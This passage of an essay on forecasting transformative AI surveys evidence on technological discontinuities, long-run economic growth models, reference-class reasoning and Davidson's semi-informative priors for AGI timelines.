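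The 32% is too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and by offering a bounty, and mostly investigated the promising ones (AI Impacts, 2019). They call their result a loose upper bound. Jumps were also most common in product features that are not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 measures of these features averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures. The size of a jump also depends on the expected growth curve. The tonnage of British warships shows eleven jumps if the expected growth was linear or exponential, but none if it was already following a steeper curve.

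A later essay, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, looks at fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list. It finds a big jump in 12 of them, or 24%, and guesses that about four, or 8%, would pass a test as strict as the one AI Impacts used. These are one person's quick judgments, mostly from reading encyclopedia articles. But the technologies weren't chosen because they were suspected of jumping, so 8% is probably closer than 32% to the true rate for an ordinary technology. One reader objected that almost anything looks smooth with enough hindsight, and that the gradual growth of European ships, for example, did not help the Aztecs. This is a good objection when the question is how AI will feel to the public, but it doesn't change how often the measures jumped.

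Grace also noticed that a jump often came with a lasting change in the pace of progress. Progress sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. She offers this as a quick observation that needs checking. There are exceptions, such as the great pyramids, after which nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

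None of the ten events changed daily life as a whole. The atomic bomb altered war and diplomacy within days, but people went on cooking, farming and travelling to work as they had the month before. The change Gordon describes needed electricity, engines, plumbing, medicine and much else, and it took about seventy years in the country that led it. A sudden leap in what AI can do would therefore have several precedents, but no country at the technological frontier has seen most of life remade within 25 years. Anyone who expects AI to do this needs a reason to think it will spread faster, or do more kinds of work, than electricity did.

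## Does the history of economic growth make a sudden acceleration plausible?

Inventions are hard to count, but economists can add up what people produce with them. Researchers have estimated gross world product, the total value of the goods and services the world makes in a year, as far back as 10,000 BCE. People who think AI could transform the world within decades and people who find that absurd both cite these estimates.

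### Steady for 150 years, faster over 10,000

Tom Davidson set out the two readings in a report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). The first is based on growth since around 1870. Income per person in the United States, which economists often use to represent the world's leading economies, has grown by about 2% a year since then, doubling every 35 years. The Great Depression is the only large interruption, and the arrival of cars, computers and the internet hardly changed that rate.

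Most long-range forecasts extend this line. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, all the experts thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates, and it did not mention AI or ask about outcomes they thought less than 10% likely.

The second reading begins 12,000 years ago. World output first grew by more than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, by more than 0.3% around 1400, and by more than 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. A third tenfold rise would bring growth to 30% a year, which is Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. The world economy would then double in less than three years. If the pattern simply continued, growth would reach that rate within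 a few decades.

Both readings can be accurate because they use different measures. Income per person in a rich country has grown at a steady rate, while growth has accelerated in total output, which also rises when the population grows or poor countries catch up. Davidson gives more weight to the steady trend for the near future, because its data are recent and good, and more to the long record for distant dates. His weighting therefore favours the steady trend for a question about the next 25 years.

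### The ideas loop

Davidson thinks one mechanism can explain both trends. For most of history, more people meant more ideas, such as a better plough or a new way of rotating crops, and these ideas raised output. More output meant more food, so more children survived, and the larger population had still more ideas.

The loop could speed up because many people can use an idea at once. Two farmers who can't use the same plough at the same time can still build ploughs to the same design. Copying every farm, workshop and worker would therefore double output with no new ideas, and better ideas would raise it further.

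Roodman (2020) gives a worked example in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, machinery and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, so each input rises by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Tripling all four raises output ninefold, to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

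Some evidence suggests that the loop operated in the distant past. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Two random rankings of five regions would match only once in 120 times. But Davidson notes that other causes could produce the same order. Eurasia, for example, seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

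Around 1880 the loop broke in the richest countries because families there had fewer children as they became wealthier, so extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. The number of researchers kept growing, but each further advance took more research than the last. Davidson thinks these two changes roughly balanced, which kept growth steady. He is about 75% confident that population growth ultimately explains the steady trend. If he is right, income growth should slow this century unless there is some new source of ideas, because the United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal.

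AI could be that source, through the feedback loop that Karnofsky expects from automated research. If machines could do all the work that people do, extra output could pay for more machines, much as it once fed more people. Davidson finds that standard growth models usually produce explosive growth when machines can replace workers in this way, even if ideas keep getting harder to find. This part of his argument uses models of twentieth-century growth, so it does not rely on estimates of the Bronze Age economy. However, it assumes that AI takes over nearly all kinds of work, and a few essential tasks that only people could do might limit growth in the whole economy.

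### An equation that reaches infinity

The simplest equation for this kind of growth is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is the size of the economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is zero, the economy always grows at the rate s, which is ordinary exponential growth, and every doubling takes equally long. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and each doubling takes only 2^(−B) times as long as the one before.

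When B is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, then 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years and the curve reaches infinity on a particular date. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth eventually passes any size but never reaches infinity.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they seem to have chosen partly as a joke. The population growth rate instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

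*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) applied the equation to world output and added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. At that ratio, the next doublings would take 13 years, 9 years, 6 years and so on, and the whole series would end after about 41 years, around 2060. Roodman's median date for this endpoint is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. His date is earlier because the curve that best fits the whole record puts growth in 2019 at about 6.5% a year, whereas actual growth since 2000 had averaged 3.7%. Other selections of the data gave him medians of 2041 and 2060.

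Davidson used the same model to estimate when growth would first exceed 30% a year. The median was 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Karnofsky reports this result as explosive growth "by 2043-2065", which runs from the median to the end of the 80% range.

Roodman thinks his equation stops applying where it predicts infinite output, so he doesn't expect output to become infinite. But he infers from that prediction that the economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. When he added natural resources that production uses up, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed. In his model, the chance that no explosion ever comes is about 1 in 10^69. That number is too small to be believable, and Roodman points out that his calculations don't account for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form.

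One of Roodman's own results supports this doubt. He also fitted the equation to income per person in France, his stand-in for the leading economies, and in the median simulated history it reaches infinity by 6600 BCE. The equation describes world output well but fails badly on income per person in the leading economies, which has grown steadily since 1870.

### One curve or several revolutions

The economist Robin Hanson had already described the same history differently. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, treated it as a few long periods, each with its own constant growth rate. His preferred model has three:

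| Period | Time for world output to double | Year it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In one of Hanson's models, industry doubles output every 6.3 years, but the world economy has never doubled that fast. He explained the gap by saying that the change from farming to industry was slow and only half complete. In a second model, industry doubles output every 15 years, but that model needs an extra period between farming and industry that he found hard to interpret.

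Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another revolution brought a similar jump, output would double every one to three weeks. Hanson's dates for such a revolution depend on what he assumes the periods have in common. Some of the dates had already passed when he wrote, and others fall as late as 2120 in his preferred model and 2162 in the second. Two or three past jumps are too few to support a much better forecast. However, using only data up to 1900, the second model predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the following century, and output grew 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth.

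In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little evidence that economic growth has followed a single long-run pattern of acceleration. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he saw almost nothing to suggest that this rise continued an older trend. He judged that a one-off change fits the record at least as well.

His main complaint is that most of the data from before modern growth is extremely unreliable. Roodman's first figure, for example, is a guess of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. His early population numbers come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman filled gaps in the income figures before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population, so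 his series shows income per person dipping in the century of the Black Death, although historians think European survivors became richer.

To check how much such errors matter, Roodman raised all the early figures by as much as a published estimate of their uncertainty allowed, then lowered them by the same amount. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050, which suggests that the overall rise doesn't depend much on these errors. But moving all the early figures in the same direction can't show whether growth increased smoothly between them or in a few steps, which is the point in dispute.

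Responding to Garfinkel's essay, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any B above zero leads to infinity. He also complained that few people in this debate specify their statistical models precisely enough to compare how well they fit. But he accepted that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, and he put significant weight on all of them being in the past. His own results support the idea of separate episodes. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of what earlier data predicted, so the Industrial Revolution was more than random variation around a smooth trend.

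J. Bradford DeLong, the economic historian whose estimates Hanson used, goes further in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013). He argues that the great break was the long nineteenth century, and that people may never again see such a profound change happen so quickly.

If growth came in separate revolutions, the economic record adds no events to the two already counted as transitions, so it gives no reason to raise a prior of between 0.5% and 8% for the next 25 years. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky replies that this history still makes another leap plausible, and that Hanson's projection is broadly similar to Roodman's. Both projections imply a dramatic acceleration this century, though under Hanson's the economy might not reach its limits until the next one. Karnofsky admits that revolutions need not follow a regular pattern, and that his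 case would be somewhat weaker without the smooth curve. The two past revolutions are a reason not to be certain that growth cannot jump again, but they provide very little evidence about whether the next jump is 20 years away or 2,000.

### Growth since 1970

For a long time, world output doubled faster and faster. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists the doublings since the year 0, using DeLong's estimates. The first took 1,000 years, and the next seven took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, ending in 1975. The doubling after that took 20 years. In Roodman's data, output took 19 years to double from its level in 2000.

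Roodman's estimate of B implies that the 15-year doubling that ended in 1975 should have been followed by doublings of about 10, 7 and 5 years. The world economy would then have been eight times as large in 1997 as in 1975, but it had only about doubled. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's error because it starts from the postwar boom, but later data also count against the model. When Roodman fitted it to data ending in 2000, the median date for reaching infinity was 2031. Adding 19 more years of data moved that date 16 years later, to 2047. A hyperbolic curve that Hanson fitted for comparison reached infinity in 2004.

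Hanson's preferred model also overestimated growth. It sets the growth rate halfway through a transition at the average of the old and new rates, which gives about 5.5% for 2020. Actual growth averaged 3.7% over the previous two decades.

Davidson answers this in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. The loop needs extra output to produce extra people, and in the leading economies extra output stopped doing so after about 1880. Models that include this change do not predict faster growth afterwards, so the lack of acceleration does not count against them. The explanation is plausible, because the fall in birth rates is well documented and was not assumed just to save a theory of growth. But accepting it means giving up the 2043 date, because we cannot make a forecast by extending an equation that stopped describing the world in about 1880. Growth would speed up again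 once AI could replace human workers, but we cannot tell from economic history when that will be.

Recent research also questions the steady trend, suggesting that the growth rate tends to fall over time. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) studies total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Economists usually assume that it grows by a constant percentage, but the paper finds strong evidence across countries and periods that it grows by a constant amount. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. On this view, even sustaining 2% growth would require something new.

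In 2021, Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He gave a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and a chance of more than one in three that it would then cause explosive growth. He saw no early signs of such growth in the economy, which he took as a reason to doubt that it would come within about 20 years. AI has advanced a great deal since then, which mostly affects the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time. Raising that figure to 90% and leaving the second at one in three would give a 30% chance of explosive growth. The second figure is harder to update, because no economy has ever had machines that could replace its workers. In Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, a later account of the debate, Davidson expects human-level AI to supply billions of virtual researchers,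 far faster than population growth could add human ones.

### Why 2% growth must also end

People who doubt explosive growth often treat 2% as the natural rate, to which the economy will return whatever happens. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, shows that it can only be temporary. An economy that grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years ends up larger by a factor of

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, which is less time than people have been farming, it would become about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's.

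Some readers replied that growth need not use more material, since people can keep making better things from the same stuff. Karnofsky addressed this objection in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. The objection is fair for the next few centuries, because a new medicine can be worth far more than an old one without weighing more. But for 2% growth to last 8,200 years, such improvements would have to continue until the average atom yielded more value than everything the world now produces. Karnofsky also cites a calculation in which energy use reaches its limits sooner. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the sun's entire output within 1,400 years and that of every star in the galaxy within 2,500.

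The argument weakens one reason for calling transformative AI too wild, which is the belief that economic growth has always been about 2% a year and always will be. Growth has not always been that fast or slow, and it cannot stay at 2% into the distant future.

It gives almost no help with timing, however. Another 25 years of 2% growth would make the economy about 1.6 times as large, which is nowhere near any physical limit. Even another thousand years would multiply it by only about 400 million. If steady growth were equally likely to end in any 25-year period over the next 8,200 years, the chance that it would end in the first would be 1 in 328, or about 0.3%.

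The argument from counting atoms also doesn't show how steady growth will end. Karnofsky lists stagnation, explosion and collapse as possibilities, and falling birth rates point towards stagnation. He thinks a gradual slowdown is not the most likely outcome, because growth has sped up over the long run. Counting atoms doesn't support that judgment, which rests on the accelerating curve that Garfinkel disputes.

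## Which past cases should AI be compared with?

Each estimate so far relies on comparing AI with past cases. People who count transitions compare it with farming and industry, while those who measure sudden jumps compare it with steamships and telegraph cables. The estimates differ largely because these comparisons differ, so it matters how people choose them.

### A textbook that took eight years

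In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls that after a year of Friday meetings the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and felt it was doing well. He asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

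Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox had guessed about two years a few minutes earlier, like everyone else, and had never considered this question. He said that about 40% of those teams had never finished, and that he could not think of any that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

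Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later called the team's method the inside view, a forecast based on the details of the present case. An outside view starts from the outcomes of comparable cases and leaves those details aside. The inside view failed here partly because the team extrapolated from its easiest chapters, which it had written while enthusiasm was highest. The team also couldn't have foreseen the particular divorces, illnesses and dealings with officials that would delay the book. Fox's figures allowed for such trouble without anyone having to predict it, because the other teams had run into it too.

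Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, and a few cases that one man remembers are a poor sample. His more general argument for the outside view is that a well-chosen class of cases shows roughly where the answer lies and can reveal that a detailed forecast is not even close. He then recommends adjusting that first estimate, or prior, for evidence about the particular case. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York, your best guess at her height is the average for women in the city. If you then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, you should raise your guess.

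An AI developer who forecasts from his own laboratory's plans is much like the textbook team, so there is good reason to distrust any date that depends on everything going to plan. But Fox could think of other teams that had written a curriculum, whereas we know of no other civilisation that has built transformative AI and so have no record of how long it takes.

### One case, many classes

Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a sixty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will live to eighty. Records for smokers give a lower figure than records for all men, and records for marathon runners give a higher one. Smokers who run marathons resemble him most, but there may be too few of them for a reliable estimate, and a class narrow enough to match him in every respect would contain only him.

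Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects more than the definition of probability as a frequency. The main rival definitions face versions of it too, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Some philosophers had thought that only the frequency definition was affected. Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. The man then has one chance of reaching eighty given that he smokes and another given that he runs, but no chance that is independent of any description. Russell similarly held that probability is relative to certain data. Treating probabilities this way clarifies what the figures mean, but the insurer still has to decide which of them to use.

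Insurers can handle the reference class problem because they make many predictions. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for someone who estimates many probabilities at once, although they cannot solve it for any single case. If one way of sorting a million customers predicts deaths better than another, the insurer will find out. The arrival of transformative AI is a single case, so by the time anyone could score the competing classes, the forecast would be useless.

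### The comparisons on offer

People who argue about AI have proposed comparing it with at least six classes of past cases. One class is ambitious research goals. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) lists 11 such goals that scientific and technical fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years.

| Past cases | What they suggest for AI | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
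| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers | Large effects that take several decades to spread | None of them could do a scientist's job |
| Earlier forecasts about AI | Success comes later than enthusiasts expect | Forecasters now have capable systems to test, and the early ones had almost none |
| Prophecies of imminent upheaval | A success rate close to zero | Few prophets described a cause that outsiders could measure |
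| Great economic transitions | A chance of 0.5% to 8% that one begins within 25 years, and much faster growth if it does | There are two or three cases, and nobody set out to cause them |
| Ambitious research goals | Fields often succeed, after decades of work | Davidson's list contains only successes, and this goal may be harder than any of them |
| The arrival of a more capable species | The less capable species lose ground, often for good, at no predictable date | People did not design those species and could not choose how to use them |

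Three of these comparisons are compatible because they answer different questions. The history of electricity bears on how fast society changes once a technology works, and past research goals bear on whether and when the technology will work at all. The arrival of a new species bears on what happens to everyone else afterwards. When people reached Australia and the Americas, most of the large animals there died out, though researchers still argue over how much hunting and climate each contributed. That is a reason to take very capable AI seriously, but it doesn't help predict when such AI might exist.

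Two of the labels also rest on assumptions about the points in dispute. Anyone who calls AI a general-purpose technology assumes that people will go on directing it as they direct electric motors, while anyone who calls it a new species assumes that it will outperform people and act on its own.

The near-zero rate for prophecies comes from taw, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong. Taw classed the expectation of a sudden leap in machine intelligence among "beliefs in coming of a new world", and put the historical success rate of such beliefs at 0%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects self-improving AI to overtake people quickly, describes and rejects this argument in *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*.

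That rate depends on who counts as a prophet. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and there is no obvious rule for whether to count it. A more serious objection is that the class measures how good prophets are, not how often the world changes. Farming and industry each brought a new world, and hardly anyone foresaw either. A long record of failed prophecies shows that prophets are about as likely to be confident whether or not an upheaval is coming. Their confidence therefore has a Bayes factor close to 1, like that of the confident start-up founder, and leaves the prior roughly where it was instead of reducing it to zero.

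Karnofsky considers a similar class, people who say that their own cause is hugely important. He accepts that most of them must be wrong, but replies that readers should judge whether his cause has better arguments and more trustworthy supporters than the others. That is reasonable, but it means giving up the outside view and examining the case itself, which the sceptic hoped to avoid.

### Is the outside view a reason to stop arguing?

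Hanson's projection that the economy could one day double every week or two is an outside view, since it extends the pattern of past growth modes without considering how the machines might work. In a 2008 post that he and Yudkowsky later argued over, Hanson warned that people keep taking the inside view even after they learn that the outside view works better, because it lets them show off what they know. He wrote that they usually justify this by explaining why the present case is exceptional, as investors did during the dotcom boom.

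Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view predicted better in the experiments that made it famous. In one, people who planned where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. Others, who only named a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to hand in their essays ten days early but handed them in one day early. They said they had finished similar work one day early in the past, so relying on that experience would have given them a more accurate prediction.

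Yudkowsky objects to applying this lesson to AI. Much the same forces shape each of a student's essays, so the next one differs from the earlier ones no more than they differ from one another. He argues that self-improving AI doesn't belong to any class of cases we have already observed. He suspects that in such situations people reach a conclusion by other means, look for a class of past cases that supports it and then present the result as the outside view.

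He calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis" and illustrates it with three choices. He would compare AI with the beginning of life and the beginning of human design, two occasions when the process that produces complex things changed completely. Both suggest that expecting business as usual is far too cautious. Hanson would pick the invention of agriculture, and taw would pick the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. Whatever happens, one of the three will be able to say afterwards that AI was obviously like his example.

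Hanson protested in the comments that he had spent a long time on Yudkowsky's detailed arguments and had never tried to end the discussion with one projection. He sees the outside and inside views as ends of a scale. As people move towards the inside end, they rely less on surface features that have proved useful in many settings and more on specialised concepts and long chains of inference. He asks how well grounded those concepts are, which is a better question than which view to take, because a long chain of plausible steps can fail at any one of them.

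Another reader cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that simple statistical models generally beat experts at forecasting political events. Someone who understood the Soviet Union's weaknesses might in principle have predicted its troubles, but such insights did not make experts as a group better forecasters. Yudkowsky answered that political experts have dreadful incentives, and wondered whether the models had been built only after the events. Tetlock's result still counts against trusting detailed stories about AI, and people who make a living from AI have hardly better incentives.

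Yudkowsky prefers to reason from causes, but he acknowledges that this leads to "weak, vague predictions", such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very rapidly. When a reader complained that "eventually" was no estimate, he replied that his probability peaked 20 to 40 years ahead, with a long tail beyond. That range did not come from his argument about self-improvement. Anyone forecasting the next 25 years needs a numerical estimate, and a rough comparison with past cases, openly stated, is easier to criticise than a private hunch.

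Daniel Kokotajlo criticizes how people use the term "outside view" in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*. From memory of hundreds of conversations, he lists methods that people call an outside view, which include forecasting from a reference class, extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias and feeling that an idea is too weird. One well-known model of AI timelines appears both on this list and on his list of inside views. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and he thinks the rest benefit from a good reputation that they don't deserve.

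His remedy is for people to name the method they are using. "This sounds like science fiction" and "two of the last 400 periods contained such an event" are both arguments for doubt, but only the second can be checked by counting. He reserves the word "analogy" for comparisons with few cases or weak similarities, such as when someone is torn between seeing AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species. By that standard, most of the six classes in the table are analogies, which can suggest what to look for but do not provide a frequency.

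### Testing a comparison

One way to test a proposed class of past cases is to ask whether AI resembles its members about as closely as they resemble one another. Kahneman's curriculum team easily passed the equivalent test when compared with other curriculum teams. Steam engines, electricity and computers differ considerably, and AI that people use as a tool would fit in well enough. AI that could do a scientist's whole job would not, because steam engines could not design better steam engines. The history of general-purpose technologies is therefore a good guide to moderate progress in AI but a poor guide to Karnofsky's feedback loop.

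The test can also be too easy to pass. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and industry took a couple of centuries. The two have so little in common that almost any large change could be grouped with them, so a forecaster learns very little from knowing that a change belongs in the group.

It also helps to choose the comparison class before knowing what answer it gives. Someone who has already decided that AI is hype will think of failed prophets, and an enthusiast will think of the steam engine. Writing down a rule for membership and then counting everything that meets it makes it harder to pick cases that fit a conclusion. As future work, Davidson suggests collecting the technologies that people predicted between about 1850 and 1920 and that seemed wildly ambitious at the time, then working out what share of them arrived. The list would include flying machines and many foolish ideas,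 and it isn't obvious in advance which side of the argument the result would favour.

Using several classes limits the damage from one bad choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster is torn between a class that gives 0% and one that gives 10%. If she weights them equally, her estimate is 5%. To get below 1%, she would have to be more than 90% sure that the first class was right. Comparing AI with prophecies therefore justifies near-certainty that nothing will happen only if she is nearly certain that AI belongs with them. Averaging can also make her estimate too high. A class that gives 60% adds six percentage points even with a weight of one tenth, so a class needs some support before she includes it.

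### Seventy failed years

Davidson considers ambitious research goals the most relevant class, since a serious scientific field is openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In his report, he tries to turn this comparison into a probability using as little information about AI as possible. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field, and who has since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived. He adds to the usual definition of AGI the requirement that it cost no more than a human doing the same work.

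Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the simplest version, in which each calendar year is an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. It is like rolling a die with an unknown number of sides and hoping for a one. Each failure makes it more likely that the die has many sides.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of N days. If every possible chance of a sunrise is equally plausible at the start, the answer is

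(N + 1) ÷ (N + 2)

The rule works as if the observer had begun with two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without. After 70 years without AGI, the same rule gives a 1 in 72 chance of AGI in the next year and a 26% chance within 25 years.

Those imaginary observations make the estimate unreliable when there is little real evidence. Laplace's rule implies that someone in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, yet ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. The estimate also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%, and if each lasts two years, it falls to 83%.

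Davidson keeps the structure of the rule but starts with a less hopeful record. His central estimate for the first year is 1 in 300, as if the observer had begun with 300 imaginary years and one success. Each real failure adds a year to the total, so after n failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + n), and the chance of another failure is (299 + n)/(300 + n). The chance of failing again the year after that is (300 + n)/(301 + n). When these fractions are multiplied together for m years, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves

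chance of m more failures = (299 + n) ÷ (299 + n + m)

chance of success within m more years = m ÷ (299 + n + m)

With n = 70 failed years since 1956 and m = 25 years to come, the chance of success is 25 ÷ (70 + 25 + 299), or 6%. Replacing 299 with 1 gives Laplace's figure, 25 ÷ 96, or 26%.

The seventy failures lower the estimate only a little. In 1956, the same formula would have given 25 ÷ 324, or about 8%, for the following 25 years. Someone who expected the work to take centuries should not be surprised that it has taken seventy years so far, which weakens the common objection that researchers have been promising thinking machines all that time. To get the present 25-year figure below 1%, one would have to put the chance of success in the first year below about 1 in 2,400. That would have been a very pessimistic view before research began, and the failures since then do little to support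 it.

Everything therefore depends on the first-year chance, which Davidson estimates from four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-year chance of AGI | Chance within 25 years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a serious research field, lower bound | 1 in 3,000 | 0.8% |
| The same, conservative estimate | 1 in 300 | 6% |
| The same, optimistic estimate | 1 in 50 | 17% |
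| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | below 1 in 100 | below 13% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1 in 130 | below 11% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 | 9% |

The conservative estimate for research fields assumes that such a field has a 25% chance of reaching its goal within a century. The limit of 1 in 100 is a check on the whole method. Davidson supposes that researchers in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and he doesn't want a formula that predicts a steady stream of them. The limit of 1 in 130 comes from counting two past transformations. It gives 11% here, rather than the earlier 18%, because the failures since 1956 have lowered the chance.

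The figure for conjectures is based on the best data, which AI Impacts collected, but Davidson trusts it least because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He says a reasonable person's estimate could differ from any of these numbers by a factor of three or more.

The starting date matters much less here than it did in the count of transitions. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, Davidson calculates a 4.2% chance by the end of 2036 if the attempts began in 1956. The figure is 4.1% if they began in 1945, with the first digital computers, and 4.8% if they began in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. Even if they began in 1650, when philosophers started trying to express reasoning in symbols, it is 2.3%.

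A constant chance of success is unrealistic, since nobody could have built AGI on the computers of 1957. Davidson therefore tried versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same, so lowering the chance in the early years raised it in the later ones. The figure for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. These versions make no assumption about how many achievements are still missing. Someone who knew that several hard ones remained would have reason to choose a lower figure.

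### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a crude way to count attempts at AGI, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960, and with far better machines. Davidson also counted attempts by effort. In one version, each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI has the same chance of producing AGI. He assumed the calendar count would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. AI was growing by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers.

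At that pace, one year of AI research adds as much to the running total, in percentage terms, as two and a half years in an ordinary field. The 64 years up to 2020 count as about 159 ordinary years of failure, and the 16 years up to 2036 count as about 40 further attempts. The formula then gives 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice the figure from counting years. Faster growth adds past failures, which lower the result, and future attempts, which raise it. The result rises overall because the added failures make little difference when the starting estimate is this low. It also depends on how growth is measured. Davidson's sources gave rates from 3% to 21% a year, and the result for 2036 would be 3% at the lowest rate and 11% at the highest.

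Counting computation raised the estimate further. Here an attempt is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop an AI system. To compare this with research effort, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a certain image-recognition score 44-fold in seven years. The computation needed had halved about five and a half times while total research effort roughly doubled, so he treated five doublings of computation as equivalent to one doubling of research. On this scale, each doubling of computation counts as about 3.3 ordinary years.

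The largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020, as computing became much cheaper and developers spent much more on it. Davidson expected 11 more doublings by 2036 if the most expensive system then cost $100 million to train, and about 21 if it cost $100 billion. The formula gives 7% in the first case, and he reports 13% for the second. He then added rough estimates of the computation that a human brain performs while growing up, and that evolution performed in producing brains. Some of these estimates imply that serious attempts began only recently, which leaves fewer failures to count, and his central figure rose to 15%.

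He had estimated the probability of AGI by 2036 at 4% based on years, 8% based on researchers and 15% based on computation. He weighted the three methods equally, set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and gave less weight to the versions that gave AGI by 2020 the highest probability. The result was 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He added that anyone who could rule out AGI before the end of 2025 should lower the 8% to 4.6%. That date has passed, and no system yet does virtually every cognitive task as well as any human.

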